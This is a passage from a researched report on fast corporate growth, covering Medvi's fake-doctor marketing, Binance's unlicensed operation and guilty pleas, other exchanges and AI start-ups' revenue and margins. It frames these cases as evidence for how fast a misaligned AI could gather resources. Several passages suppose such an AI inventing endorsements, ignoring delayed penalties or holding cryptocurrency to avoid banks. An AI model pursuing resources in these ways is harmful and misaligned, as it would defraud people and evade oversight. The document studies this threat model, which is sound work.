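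Suppose a seller receives $179 from each new patient and must pay its doctor, pharmacy and affiliate a total of $150 one month later. If 1,000 patients sign up before the first payment is due, a seller that started with nothing will have $179,000 in the bank. Only $29,000 of that is its own, and if it spends the rest and sales then fall, it will struggle to pay its bills.

Medvi did stop paying The Offer, but it did so because a rival, Remedy Meds, bought The Offer's business in August 2025 and gained access to a year of data about Medvi's customers and advertising. Medvi then refused to pay two invoices totaling $1.06 million. Gallagher told the court under oath that Medvi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". His statement is good evidence that Medvi was solvent, but it doesn't show how much money the company had kept.

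### Invented doctors and the FDA's letter

On 3 April 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many of them from doctors who apparently did not exist. One was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". Another, Dr Robert Whitworth, had a Facebook page that was listed as an "Entertainment website" and gave an address in Montana that doesn't seem to exist. Business Insider found a supposed doctor whose page had an Angolan phone number and had once belonged to a gospel musician. After Business Insider contacted Gallagher, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

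Medvi's own site had similar problems. In May 2025 Futurism found weight-loss pictures there that were old photographs with AI-generated faces added. At least one real doctor listed on the site told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company. Gallagher later admitted to the Times that Medvi's first site had used altered photographs. The Times reported that Medvi had stopped doing this, but Harrison Dupré (2026) says in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that this was untrue.

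The FDA had already sent warning letters to Medvi and 29 other telehealth companies on 20 February 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. In its letter to Medvi, the FDA objected to marketing on medvi.io that made the company look like the maker of the drugs and implied that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency warned that it could seize products or seek a court order if Medvi didn't fix the problems.

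Medvi replied publicly on 8 April that it had never received a letter from the FDA. It said that the letter was really meant for an affiliate that owned medvi.io, and that it had made the affiliate remove the material. But the FDA addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC at the company's Delaware address. Harrison Dupré also found that medvi.io had previously told visitors to contact Medvi's main email address, and that Medvi's main site had shown the same misleading bottles in December 2025, when the FDA recorded the violations. Medvi did not answer her questions about who the affiliate was or when it had taken over the site.

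Gallagher has given different explanations for the invented doctors. He told Business Insider that Medvi's policy was to label actors and AI-generated doctors or not use them, and that it worked to remove affiliates' advertisements that broke this rule. On social media he compared the pictures to stock photographs of doctors. The statement of 8 April said Medvi had only recently learned of the advertisements and now prohibited them.

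Affiliates can't account for all of this. Gallagher estimated that they ran "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising, and the altered photographs on its first site were Medvi's own.

### Lawsuits

Keeler counted five lawsuits involving Medvi by early April 2026, one of which the plaintiff had already dropped.

| Case | Main claim | Position in early April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Siuksta v. MEDVi | Unwanted text messages | Medvi didn't respond, and Siuksta withdrew the case |
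| Starling v. MEDVi | Unwanted text messages | Medvi denied sending unlawful texts |
| James v. Medvi | Affiliates' spam emails with false headers | Filed in March 2026 |
| The Offer v. MEDVi | Unpaid commissions | The court let The Offer attach assets of Medvi and Gallagher to secure the debt |
| Day v. OpenLoop | Worthless weight-loss tablets | OpenLoop and Triad Rx asked the court to dismiss it; Medvi was not a defendant |

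The spam case seeks $1,000 for each illegal email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. One email to each of 100,000 people would come to $100 million, a quarter of Medvi's 2025 sales. The plaintiff could win that much only if the court let the case go ahead for the whole group and then found Medvi responsible for its affiliates.

Day's case is about tablets of tirzepatide, the active ingredient in Zepbound. The approved version is an injection. Day argues that digestion destroys the drug before it can work, and a neurosurgeon told Futurism that there was no published human evidence for the tablets. OpenLoop and Triad Rx respond that compounding is legal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*. OpenLoop also says Medvi is a separate business that controlled its own marketing.

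Regulators have continued to act against other sellers. In a June letter to OrderlyMeds, the FDA (2026) again threatened seizure and court orders over compounded GLP-1 drugs. The Fashion Law's *As GLP-1s Transform Telehealth, the FTC Takes Aim at Hims* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sued Hims & Hers, a larger competitor, but that case concerns subscriptions and privacy. In November, Pifer Parduhn's *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (2026) reported that supporters of compounding still argue it lowers prices and gives more people access to treatment.

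### Did the speed depend on the disputed conduct?

Some of it probably did. Medvi was one of at least a dozen websites that sold the same tablets through OpenLoop, and Keeler concludes that it was probably the biggest. The others could use much the same doctors and pharmacies, so access to them can't explain why Medvi outgrew its competitors. The most obvious remaining difference is marketing, which is also what most of the complaints are about.

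Invented doctors would also have been especially useful to a new company, because a picture of a doctor can make an unfamiliar website seem trustworthy in seconds. Few patients would have heard of Medvi in 2024, whereas Wiz's founders could point to a business they had sold to Microsoft.

On the other hand, demand for these drugs was enormous, and the low price would have attracted many people without any fake endorsements. The Offer, an affiliate, claimed that it alone brought Medvi tens of millions of dollars a month. Even $20 million would be about 60% of Medvi's average monthly sales for 2025. The Offer has an interest in making its work look valuable, and Keeler thinks its commissions and the spam emails were probably part of the same system. But the lawsuits don't establish that The Offer itself used false advertising, and no published figures show how much of Medvi's sales came from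 honest advertisements.

The drugs raise another legal problem. Pharmacies generally can't copy an approved drug except in certain cases, such as a shortage. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, so most of Medvi's 2025 sales must have come after both shortages ended. Many sellers responded by adding ingredients such as vitamin B12 and calling the result personalised. The FDA said in April 2026 that such a product may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents why a particular patient needs it.

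Medvi's $401 million is therefore poor evidence of how fast a company can grow by lawful trade alone. It is still relevant to an upper limit on how fast an AI could gather resources, because a misaligned AI might be at least as willing as Medvi to invent doctors. If false advertising did speed up Medvi's growth, the case is evidence against the premise that lawful trade is the fastest way to gather resources.

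### Midjourney and Surge AI

Midjourney, one of the tools Gallagher used, is a better-established example of growth without outside investors. It opened its image generator to the public in July 2022, and its founder, David Holz, said within weeks that the company was already profitable. The Information reported that Midjourney had revenue of about $200 million in 2023 and a staff of about 40, or about $5 million per employee.

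By the same reasoning as for Medvi, Midjourney's run rate must have reached $200 million by the end of 2023, less than 18 months after its public release. It saved work by running inside Discord, a chat service that already had millions of users, and by renting computing power. It charged most users a monthly subscription from early on, so it didn't need investors to fund a large free service like ChatGPT's. Midjourney also has legal disputes, including a copyright lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed in June 2025.

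Surge AI grew larger but took longer. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 to supply AI developers with training data, such as answers that people have written or graded. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge had made more than $1 billion in revenue the year before, was profitable and had never taken outside investment. Its rival Scale AI, which had raised a lot of money from investors, had $870 million in revenue.

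Published counts of Surge's employees range from about 110 to 250, which would mean revenue of at least $4 million per employee. But far more contractors produce what the company sells, and AI developers are paying for their judgement. In May 2025, a contractor sued Surge, alleging that it misclassified its workers as independent contractors rather than employees. If the courts agreed, Surge's headcount would rise enormously, even though the same people would be doing the work.

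## Binance: growth without a fixed legal home

Binance, a website where people trade cryptocurrencies, opened in July 2017 and became the largest cryptocurrency exchange in about 165 days. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said it made more than $200 million in profit in roughly its first six months. Binance did this without a bank account, a public address or the registration that American law required. Six years later, the company and Zhao pleaded guilty to federal charges, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

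### The first year

Zhao paid for the launch with an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens. The sale raised $15 million and the exchange opened 11 days later, according to *World’s Largest Crypto Exchange Eyes $1 Billion Profit Amid Rout* (Wang, 2018). Wiz's founders also raised money before they had a product, but their investors joined the board. Buyers of Binance's token, BNB, got lower trading fees but no say in the company.

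Building the exchange took longer than 11 days. According to the South China Morning Post's *How China's crackdown helped Binance become the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange*, Zhao had spent eight years developing trading systems for companies such as Bloomberg and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. He had also been chief technology officer of OKCoin, a rival exchange. The 165 days don't include this preparation, much as Lovable's eight months don't include the work on GPT Engineer.

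Binance also opened at a very good time. Bitcoin was heading for a record price of nearly $20,000 in December 2017, and people were rushing to buy other cryptocurrencies too. This was a demand shock, like the pandemic for Zoom. Zhao said in *Binance Chief Executive Officer Zhao Changpeng Interview* (Kon, 2018) that 240,000 people signed up in a single hour in January 2018, and that Binance was adding a couple of million users a week. That pace can't have lasted, because Binance would have reached 10 million users in February. It had 9 million around the middle of the year (Wang and Robertson, 2018, *Crypto Giant Binance to Offer Euro Trading Pairs This Year*) and 10 million in July.

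China unintentionally helped Binance when it closed its domestic exchanges in September 2017. Zhao quickly moved Binance's headquarters and servers to Tokyo. He told the South China Morning Post that his Chinese competitors were busy adapting to the new rules, which gave Binance time to grow.

Most of the financial figures come from Zhao. Asia Times (2018) quotes his profit figures for the first two quarters, and The Block's *Binance expects to make between $800 million and $1 billion in profits* (2020) gives those for 2019 and 2020. The last figure in the table is from a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reprinted in HackerNoon's *Binance's Revenue Breakdown* (2023).

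| Period | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| First three months | Profit of $7.5 million |
| Next three months | Profit of $200 million |
| January to June 2018 | Revenue of about $300 million, or profit of $350 million |
| 2019 | Profit of about $570 million |
| 2020 | Expected profit of $800 million to $1 billion |
| June 2018 to July 2021 | Revenue of at least $11.6 billion |

The profit that the South China Morning Post reports for Binance in early 2018 is higher than the revenue that Wang reports, which isn't normally possible. Cryptocurrency prices were falling, so gains on Binance's own holdings are unlikely to explain the difference.

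Even if Zhao overstated the profit by a factor of two, Binance still made about $100 million in its first six months. Lovable took eight months from its relaunch to reach $100 million in *annualised* sales, and its actual sales by then were far lower. Binance is therefore strong evidence against the premise that the record-holding software companies show the fastest feasible growth.

The profit may have lost value before Binance spent it. Because the company had no bank account, it presumably held most of its money in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin lost 52% of its value in the first half of 2018, so $200 million held in bitcoin from January would have been worth $96 million by July.

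### How an exchange earns money

An exchange matches buyers with sellers and takes a small share of each trade, so its trading revenue is the volume traded multiplied by the fee.

Wang gives Binance's average daily volume in mid-2018 as about $1.5 billion. At that rate, customers would have traded $271.5 billion over the 181 days from January to June, and Binance's revenue of $300 million would be about 0.11% of that. At the time, Binance charged the buyer and the seller 0.1% each and halved the fee for customers who paid it in BNB, so 0.11% is roughly what it would have earned if most customers used the discount. However, trading was heavier in January than in June, so the half-year average may have been higher. If it was $3 billion a day, revenue would be only about 0.055% of volume.

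Software matches buyers with sellers, so an extra trade costs the exchange almost nothing. Servers, security and customer support cost a lot, but these costs rise much more slowly than trading volume. On Binance's busiest days in late 2017, customers traded as much as $11 billion. At 0.11% of volume, one such day would bring in about $12 million, compared with $1.65 million on an average day in mid-2018. Cursor, by contrast, had to pay a supplier for every request its users made.

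Revenue falls just as easily when people lose interest. Zhao said profit dropped from $200 million in the first quarter of 2018 to $150 million in the second.

### A famous founder and no public address

In March 2018, Bloomberg described Binance as having no bank account or public address. By then Binance had dropped its plan for a base in Japan, whose regulator had told it to stop operating there without a licence. Hong Kong's securities regulator had also warned it not to trade certain tokens. Later that year Zhao said Binance's headquarters were wherever its leadership team went.

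Binance could operate without a bank because its main platform only let customers trade one cryptocurrency for another. Customers deposited coins they already owned, which many had presumably bought with ordinary money on an exchange that had a bank. Binance therefore relied indirectly on other companies' legal standing, as Medvi did when it sold drugs through other firms' doctors and pharmacies.

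Binance also knew little about its customers. For years, people could open an account and trade with only an email address, according to the US Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. The company began asking all users for identification in August 2021 but let existing users trade without it until May 2022.

But customers knew a good deal about Binance, including who ran it. Zhao had more than 139,000 followers on Twitter, appeared on the cover of *Forbes* and drew crowds at conferences. The company was also hiring openly and planned an office in Jersey with up to 100 staff.

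In August 2017, a month after Binance launched, Sequoia began negotiating for a stake of nearly 11% at a valuation of about $80 million, according to Hong Kong court filings described by Fortune (2018). By December, IDG Capital was offering to invest at valuations of $400 million and then $1 billion. Sequoia's Chinese arm accused Zhao of breaking an exclusivity agreement and obtained an injunction. The Block's *Binance CEO is suing Sequoia Capital for damages* reports that the injunction stopped him from raising money until March 2018, and that the case against him was later dismissed.

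Zhao told the South China Morning Post that he had decided Binance didn't need outside money, but he also sued Sequoia for depriving him of the chance to raise it on good terms. Either way, Binance grew without the investment. The dispute also shows that a company with no fixed address could still be subject to a court order, because a court could name its founder.

### The guilty pleas

Binance and Zhao pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023, more than six years after the exchange launched. The company admitted failing to register as a money transmitter, failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and breaking American sanctions. Between January 2018 and May 2022, its system matched American users with users in Iran in trades worth more than $898 million. Binance had never filed a report of suspicious activity with the American authorities.

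Binance agreed to forfeit $2.51 billion and pay a $1.81 billion fine. It also had to accept an independent monitor for three years and improve its controls. Zhao resigned as chief executive, and prosecutors agreed to recommend a $50 million fine for him, according to the *Government’s Motion on Proposed Plea Proceedings* (2023). The recommended fine was at most 5% of the $1 billion to $2 billion he had claimed to be worth in February 2018.

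Breaking the law almost certainly helped Binance grow. In a 2019 chat message quoted by The Record, Zhao wrote that the company would have been smaller if it had blocked American users from the first day. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said in a speech that Zhao had told senior managers the United States represented 20% to 30% of potential revenue.

Without that share, Binance's revenue for the first half of 2018 would still have been $210 million to $240 million. But Binance would probably have lost more than that share, because large American traders made it easier for everyone else to find someone to trade with. That is why Binance worked to keep them even after announcing in 2019 that it would block American users. Zhao also knew that some customers elsewhere would leave if they had to identify themselves. Binance might still have grown extremely fast if it had obeyed the law,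 but the published figures are not enough to determine how fast.

### How much of the profit survived

By Zhao's own figures, the settlement was larger than Binance's total profit in its first three and a half years. The quarterly profits to June 2018, his forecast for the rest of that year and the annual figures for 2019 and 2020 add up to about $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion.

The crypto boom of 2021 saved Binance. Customers traded $9.58 trillion on the exchange that year, more than 17 times the pace of mid-2018. Much of the $11.6 billion in revenue that the SEC alleged for June 2018 to July 2021 probably came in the last few months of that period. The settlement equaled 37% of this revenue, so it would have taken all the profit from those three years only if costs had exceeded 63% of revenue. Binance also earned fees for more than two years after that before it settled.

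Binance probably kept some of its early profit, but the amount is unknown without audited accounts. The SEC dropped its lawsuit in May 2025, so no court tested its revenue figure.

Taken on its own, the part of Binance's business that broke American law seems to have lost money. American users brought in more than $1.6 billion in profit between August 2017 and October 2022, and the settlement cost about 2.7 times as much. But those users also helped make Binance the largest exchange, and it kept that position.

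Retained resources exclude what a company owes, so in hindsight some of Binance's early profit doesn't count. But Binance could spend that money for six years before anyone made it pay the penalty. A company that wants to survive has to weigh such a penalty against its profits, but an AI that wanted money for computing power within a year or two might not care about a penalty that came in the sixth.

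### Licences, a monitor and a theft

Binance kept gaining customers after the guilty pleas. According to Fortune (2024), it had 200 million users by June 2024, including 30 million who had joined that year, and Mastercard had resumed payments to the exchange after suspending them. Zhao served a four-month prison sentence in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Binance has since acquired a fixed legal home. Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تبني إطاراً تنظيمياً في «سوق أبوظبي»* (2026) ("Binance builds a regulatory framework in Abu Dhabi's market") reports that its global operations came under Abu Dhabi's financial rules on 5 January 2026, as it moved away from a structure centred on the Cayman Islands. Three licensed companies in Abu Dhabi now handle trading, clearing and brokerage. Emirates 24|7's *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (2026) reports that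 Binance also received preliminary approval in November to set up a regulated business in Bhutan.

Binance was still under its court-ordered monitor in September 2026, according to Daodu (2026) in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*. The US Justice Department is reviewing whether Binance has kept to the 2023 settlement and whether it has broken sanctions on Iran. According to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) ("Binance faces US review over settlement compliance and possible huge fine"), prosecutors have not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation may end without charges.

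A theft in 2026 gave some idea of how much money Binance now has. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the company, and the FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea. Three days later, The Irish Times' *Binance says 90% of losses from $6.3bn hack covered* (2026) reported that the company was using its own assets to cover customers' losses. Kommersant's *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026) ("Binance reimburses its customers for $6.3bn stolen by hackers") reported that Binance had repaid everything from its reserves by 12 November.

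Binance could therefore find almost one and a half times the cost of its 2023 settlement within two weeks. This doesn't show how much of its early profit was left, because the company had earned fees for three more years. Customers traded $7.1 trillion on the exchange in 2025 alone. Binance had also received $2 billion from the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX that March.

Having a legal home helped Binance respond to the theft. *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* (Varghese) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi granted the company's request to freeze $6.5 billion in assets. The thieves had gained control of more money in a day than Binance reported as profit in its first three and a half years. This counts against the premise that lawful trade is the fastest way to gather resources, although it is unclear how much of the money the thieves can spend.

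### BTC-e and Hyperliquid

BTC-e, an exchange that opened in 2011, did not tell customers who ran it. American prosecutors say it served more than a million users and processed over $9 billion in transactions. It had not registered with the American authorities and asked customers for little more than a username, a password and an email address. Its operators ran the website through shell companies in several countries.

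In July 2017, the month Binance opened, Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian whom the United States accused of running the exchange BTC-e. American authorities shut BTC-e down and fined it $110 million. In 2024 Vinnik pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and the following year he returned to Russia in a prisoner swap.

BTC-e shows that some people will send money to complete strangers, but it grew far less than Binance. Prosecutors' total for its six years was less than the $11 billion that Binance's customers traded on its busiest days. The comparison is rough, because prosecutors may have counted deposits and withdrawals rather than trades, and the whole crypto market was much smaller for most of the time BTC-e operated. Hidden operators may also have put customers off. These two cases alone aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

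Hyperliquid comes closer to Binance in scale, with a far smaller staff. It opened in 2023 and mostly offers perpetual futures, which are bets with no end date on a cryptocurrency's price. In 2025 its co-founder Jeff Yan said the core team had 11 people. The exchange runs on its own blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, so outsiders can add up its trades without relying on company announcements.

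In August 2025, Hyperliquid's customers traded nearly $400 billion and paid about $106 million in fees, or roughly 0.03% of the volume. At that rate, fees would come to almost $1.3 billion a year, or about $115 million for each of the team's 11 members. Medvi's sales came to $200 million per employee, but other companies did most of its work. Hyperliquid's headcount likewise leaves out the operators of the computers that run the blockchain and the outside developers who build on it.

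An automatic fund spends nearly all of Hyperliquid's fees on buying HYPE, the exchange's own token, which supports the token's price. The founders benefit if their HYPE becomes more valuable, but the exchange doesn't build up cash as Binance did.

Hyperliquid raised no venture capital and does not ask customers for identity documents. It takes deposits in digital dollars, so it can receive them without its own bank account. But its founders are public figures, and people still have to make decisions when something goes wrong. In March 2025, for example, the operators of its blockchain voted to close a market after a trader manipulated the price of a small token.

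### When customers accept a weak legal identity

All three exchanges took large sums from people who had little idea which country's courts could help them. A weak legal identity therefore doesn't always prevent fast growth, though it would have for Wiz, whose customers would have rejected it at the start of vetting.

Binance could grow this way because customers paid in cryptocurrency, so no bank had to approve the exchange before it could take deposits. The growth was also possible because much of it came during booms, when people feared missing out and had less patience for checking. Where Binance depended on the ordinary payment system, it lost business because of its legal problems, as Mastercard's suspension shows.

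An AI could meet the first condition, since it can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. It would have to wait for the second, and it would have to compete with Binance and with others that Binance did not face in 2017. It would also lack a publicly known founder. Binance's legal home was unclear, but its founder, Zhao, was one of the best-known people in the industry, and Hyperliquid's founders are also public. Of the three, only BTC-e kept its operators hidden, and its growth record is by far the least impressive.

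## How much of their revenue the companies kept

A company that announces $100 million of ARR may have kept only $1 million or $2 million from its sales, or may have lost money on them. Its revenue for the past year is much lower than its ARR, and most of that revenue goes to costs.

### From $100 million of ARR to money kept

If a company's ARR rises at a constant percentage rate from $1 million to $100 million in one year, its ARR after a fraction t of the year is 100^t million dollars. The average over the year is $21.5 million, which matches the revenue calculated earlier. The company earns only about $2 million of this in the first six months and almost $15 million in the last three.

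At Lovable's gross margin of 36%, that revenue leaves $7.7 million for wages, rent and tax, while at Cursor's gross margin of −23% it results in a loss of $4.9 million before wages.

The table continues the calculation with invented costs. The company refunds $500,000, employs an average of 20 people at $150,000 each, and pays 25% tax on any profit.

| Millions of dollars | Gross margin of 36% | Gross margin of −23% |
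|---|---|---|
| Revenue before refunds | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Direct costs | −13.8 | −26.4 |
| Refunds | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wages | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Marketing | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Rent, insurance and legal fees | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.4 | 0 |
| Left at the end of the year | 1.3 | −10.9 |

At the higher margin, the company keeps $1.3 million, or 6% of its revenue and 1.3% of its ARR. At the lower margin, it needs about $11 million from investors to get through the year.

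The result depends heavily on how many people the company employs. Dholakia and colleagues give an average of $1.13 million of ARR per employee for "supernovas", the fastest-growing AI start-ups, and $164,000 for the slower "shooting stars". At those rates, a supernova with $100 million of ARR would have 88 employees, and a shooting star of the same size would have 610. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, annual wages would be $13 million for the supernova and $92 million for the shooting star. The supernova could pay them from its gross profit of $25 million, despite its low gross margin of 25%, while the shooting star's 60% margin would give it only $60 million. A shooting star would probably need fewer people per dollar of sales as it grew, however.

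Most of the harm from losing customers comes later. Suppose a company spends $40 on advertising to win a subscriber who pays $25 a month. At a 36% margin, the subscriber contributes $9 a month, so the company doesn't recover its $40 until the fifth month. If the subscriber leaves after three months, the company has lost $13. A company with $100 million of ARR that loses 5% of it each month to departing customers has to sell $5 million of new ARR a month to avoid shrinking.

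The company may not be free to spend even the $1.3 million. If it has promised to rent $10 million of computing power next year, a fall in sales could wipe out everything it kept. 龙 (2026) reports in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* ("Cash burn and revenue both triple as OpenAI's first-quarter figures highlight AI's profit problem") that OpenAI's commitments to cloud providers were an estimated $665 billion at the end of 2025. That was about 51 times its revenue for the year, and most of it did not appear on its balance sheet. Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion.

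### When customers pay early or late

When customers pay for a year in advance, a company collects cash before recognising it as revenue. If all the hypothetical company's customers did this, it would collect $100 million during the year, $99 million of it from new subscriptions and $1 million from renewals. It would recognise only $21.5 million in revenue, and would owe customers the other $78.5 million in service.

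Providing that service would cost about $50 million at a 36% margin and about $97 million at −23%, which is more than customers had paid for it. A company that loses money on every sale can therefore have plenty of cash while it is growing and run out soon after it stops. Advance payments were much safer for Zoom because its margin was high, but they still supplied about $650 million of its cash in the pandemic year.

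Retained resources exclude this money because the company owes something in return for it. A seller that planned to disappear could spend it all, but that would be fraud, and hard to do at scale. Customers can often reverse card payments for a service they never receive, and payment processors may hold back part of a new seller's money for that reason.

Large businesses often pay a month or two after they receive the service, which has the opposite effect. If all the hypothetical company's customers paid after 45 days, it would have collected $12.1 million by the end of the year and would still be waiting for $9.4 million, or 44% of its revenue. Even at a 36% margin, its direct costs would be $13.8 million, so if it paid its suppliers immediately, it would be short of cash before paying any staff.

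### Gross margins across the industry

The investment firm ICONIQ surveys about 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. According to SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*, the average gross margin on these products was 41% in 2024. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) gives 45% for 2025 and projects 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. The previous edition, ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026), projected a similar margin for 2026, about 52%.

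The table applies these averages, and the two from Bessemer, to the hypothetical company.

| Companies | Average gross margin | Left from $21.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer's supernovas | 25% | $5.4 million |
| ICONIQ's survey, 2024 | 41% | $8.8 million |
| ICONIQ's survey, 2025 | 45% | $9.7 million |
| ICONIQ's survey, 2026 (projected) | 53% | $11.4 million |
| Bessemer's shooting stars | 60% | $12.9 million |

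ICONIQ relies on reports from executives, some of whom run companies it has invested in. Its averages are also a poor guide to the record-holders, because few of the companies it surveys grow nearly as fast. Bessemer's figures suggest that the fastest growers keep the smallest share of each sale, and Dholakia and colleagues note that the supernovas' margins are often negative. Low prices are probably part of the reason, since a company that charges less than its product costs to deliver will find customers more easily.

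Margins can improve even as computing takes up more of the budget. Two-thirds of the companies in ICONIQ's later survey had reduced the cost of each request relative to the revenue it earned. But SaaStr reports that as products grow, the share of total spending that goes to running models rises from 20% to 23%, while the share that goes to staff falls from 32% to 26%. Costs are hard to predict when an AI agent decides how much work to do. One company told ICONIQ that it had budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost rose above $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected their work.

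### Computing costs booked as marketing

The Information reports that some start-ups, including Cursor, count part of their computing costs as marketing, which raises their gross margins but doesn't reduce their losses. OpenAI may do the same. Its 2025 accounts imply a gross margin of 43% but list $5.73 billion separately as sales and marketing. The journalist Ed Zitron suspects that this figure includes the cost of running models, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了* ("OpenAI's '$5.7 billion in sales expenses' exceeds Coca-Cola's and may have inflated its gross margin").

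The accounts offer some support for this. Zitron found that OpenAI recorded $527 million of charges from Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, as sales and marketing. If all of that paid for running models, moving it into the cost of revenue would lower the gross margin from 43% to 39%. OpenAI also rents computing power from other companies, so the full amount could be larger. In the extreme case, where all sales and marketing spending went to computing, the margin would be about −1%. The operating loss would be $20.92 billion in all three cases, so it is a better guide than gross margin to what OpenAI kept.

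Anthropic's gross margin is uncertain for a different reason. The company spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but Sacra points out that this includes work other than serving customers. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook estimated the quarter's gross margin at about 44%. The true figure could be higher if much of the computing went into training new models, or lower if the cloud companies' share of sales, which Anthropic records as marketing, counted as a direct cost.

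### Inflated ARR

The calculation so far has assumed that the headline ARR is accurate. Six venture capitalists told Fortune that founders count trials, one-off deals and contracts that have not started as recurring revenue (Garfinkle, 2025, *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*).

One investor described a founder who claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked about the contract, the founder said it was a two-week trial and that he had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying. If he calculated the ARR by multiplying the payment for those two weeks by 26, the customer had paid only $12,500.

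Other start-ups sign yearly contracts that the customer can cancel early. A customer that agrees to pay $1 million a year but can leave after three months has committed to only $250,000. Garfinkle writes that in the earlier software industry, 80% to 90% of the value of signed contracts typically turned into ARR, so counting them early did less harm. Scott Stevenson, founder of the contract-review company Spellbook, called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups", lesbarclays reports in *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*. Palazzolo reports in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* that some start-ups also include one-off consulting fees in ARR, or show investors sales they only hope to make.

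Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* uses stricter definitions. It does not count unpaid trials as revenue, and it counts usage-based sales as revenue but not as recurring revenue, because nobody guarantees that they will repeat the next month. By that standard, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was not recurring, although customers did pay for it.

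If a fifth of the hypothetical company's ARR had not been real throughout the year, its revenue would have been $17.2 million instead of $21.5 million. At a 36% margin, that would have left $6.2 million before wages, and almost nothing after the other costs in the table.

It is unclear how common these practices are, because much of the evidence comes from complaints by unnamed investors. Garfinkle mentions Cursor and Lovable as examples of fast growth but doesn't accuse either of inflating its ARR.

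### The eight companies compared

The table covers different periods for different companies, because few of them have published accounts for the time when they were growing fastest. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company and period | Revenue | Gross margin | Profit, loss or cash flow | Cash held or money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, from $1 million to $100 million of ARR | About $32 million (estimate) | — | — | $600 million raised |
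| Zoom, year to January 2021 | $2.65 billion | 69% | $1.39 billion in cash after buying equipment | $1.98 billion raised during the year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 43% | Operating loss of $20.92 billion | About $40 billion in cash and securities |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | — (43% left after all computing) | Operating loss of $1.26 billion, but $6.6 billion in cash from operations | $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments |
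| Cursor, November 2025 to January 2026 | About $300 million (estimate) | −23% | Loss of about $70 million before research, marketing and rent | $2.7 billion in cash, with $550 million owed |
| Lovable, relaunch to September 2026 | A little over $400 million (estimate) | 36% (May 2025 only) | — | About $950 million raised |
| Medvi, 2025 | $401 million | — | — | — |
| Binance, first six months | — | — | Profit of about $208 million, according to its founder | $15 million raised from its token sale |

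Of the eight, only Zoom, Anthropic and Binance clearly brought in more cash than they spent running the business in the period shown. Medvi probably did too, since it grew without outside investors. Zoom's cash surplus of $1.39 billion was 52% of its revenue, or about 28% without the rise in advance payments. Binance's profit figure is the least certain of the three because it comes from Zhao rather than audited accounts.

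Anthropic had only just begun to keep some of its revenue, five years after it was founded. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the first half of 2026, it had about $3.45 billion in cash left after running the business and buying equipment, or 21% of its revenue.

Most of the record-holders look much slower when measured by the money they kept instead of their revenue. OpenAI passed $1 billion in annualised revenue about nine months after ChatGPT's launch, but was still losing money three years later. Binance is the exception, if Zhao's figures are roughly right.

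### Why revenue can understate a company's resources

A company can control far more money than it has earned, because investors pay for growth they expect. OpenAI reportedly took in $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but its cash and securities rose from $40 billion to more than $73 billion, mainly because of its March funding round.

Smaller companies can do this too. According to Sacra, investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion when it had about $100 million of ARR. At the same ratio, the hypothetical company would also be worth $1.8 billion at the end of its year. It could sell a tenth of its shares for $180 million, which is more than eight times its revenue for the year and about 140 times the $1.3 million it kept.

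Companies with valuable shares can also pay with them instead of cash. OpenAI gave its staff more than $2.3 billion in shares and similar rewards in the first quarter of 2026, and SpaceX used its own shares to buy Cursor.

This gives founders a reason to exaggerate, since at a valuation of 18 times ARR, every $1 million of overstated ARR adds $18 million to the company's value. Anton Korinek, an economist, told Garfinkle that investors with a lot of money to invest are also looking for high ARR figures to justify higher valuations. An inflated ARR figure can therefore bring in cash, although misleading investors about it may be fraud.

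An upper limit on a company's total resources has to include investors' money, and its past sales are little help in predicting how quickly it can raise that money.

### Who controls investors' money

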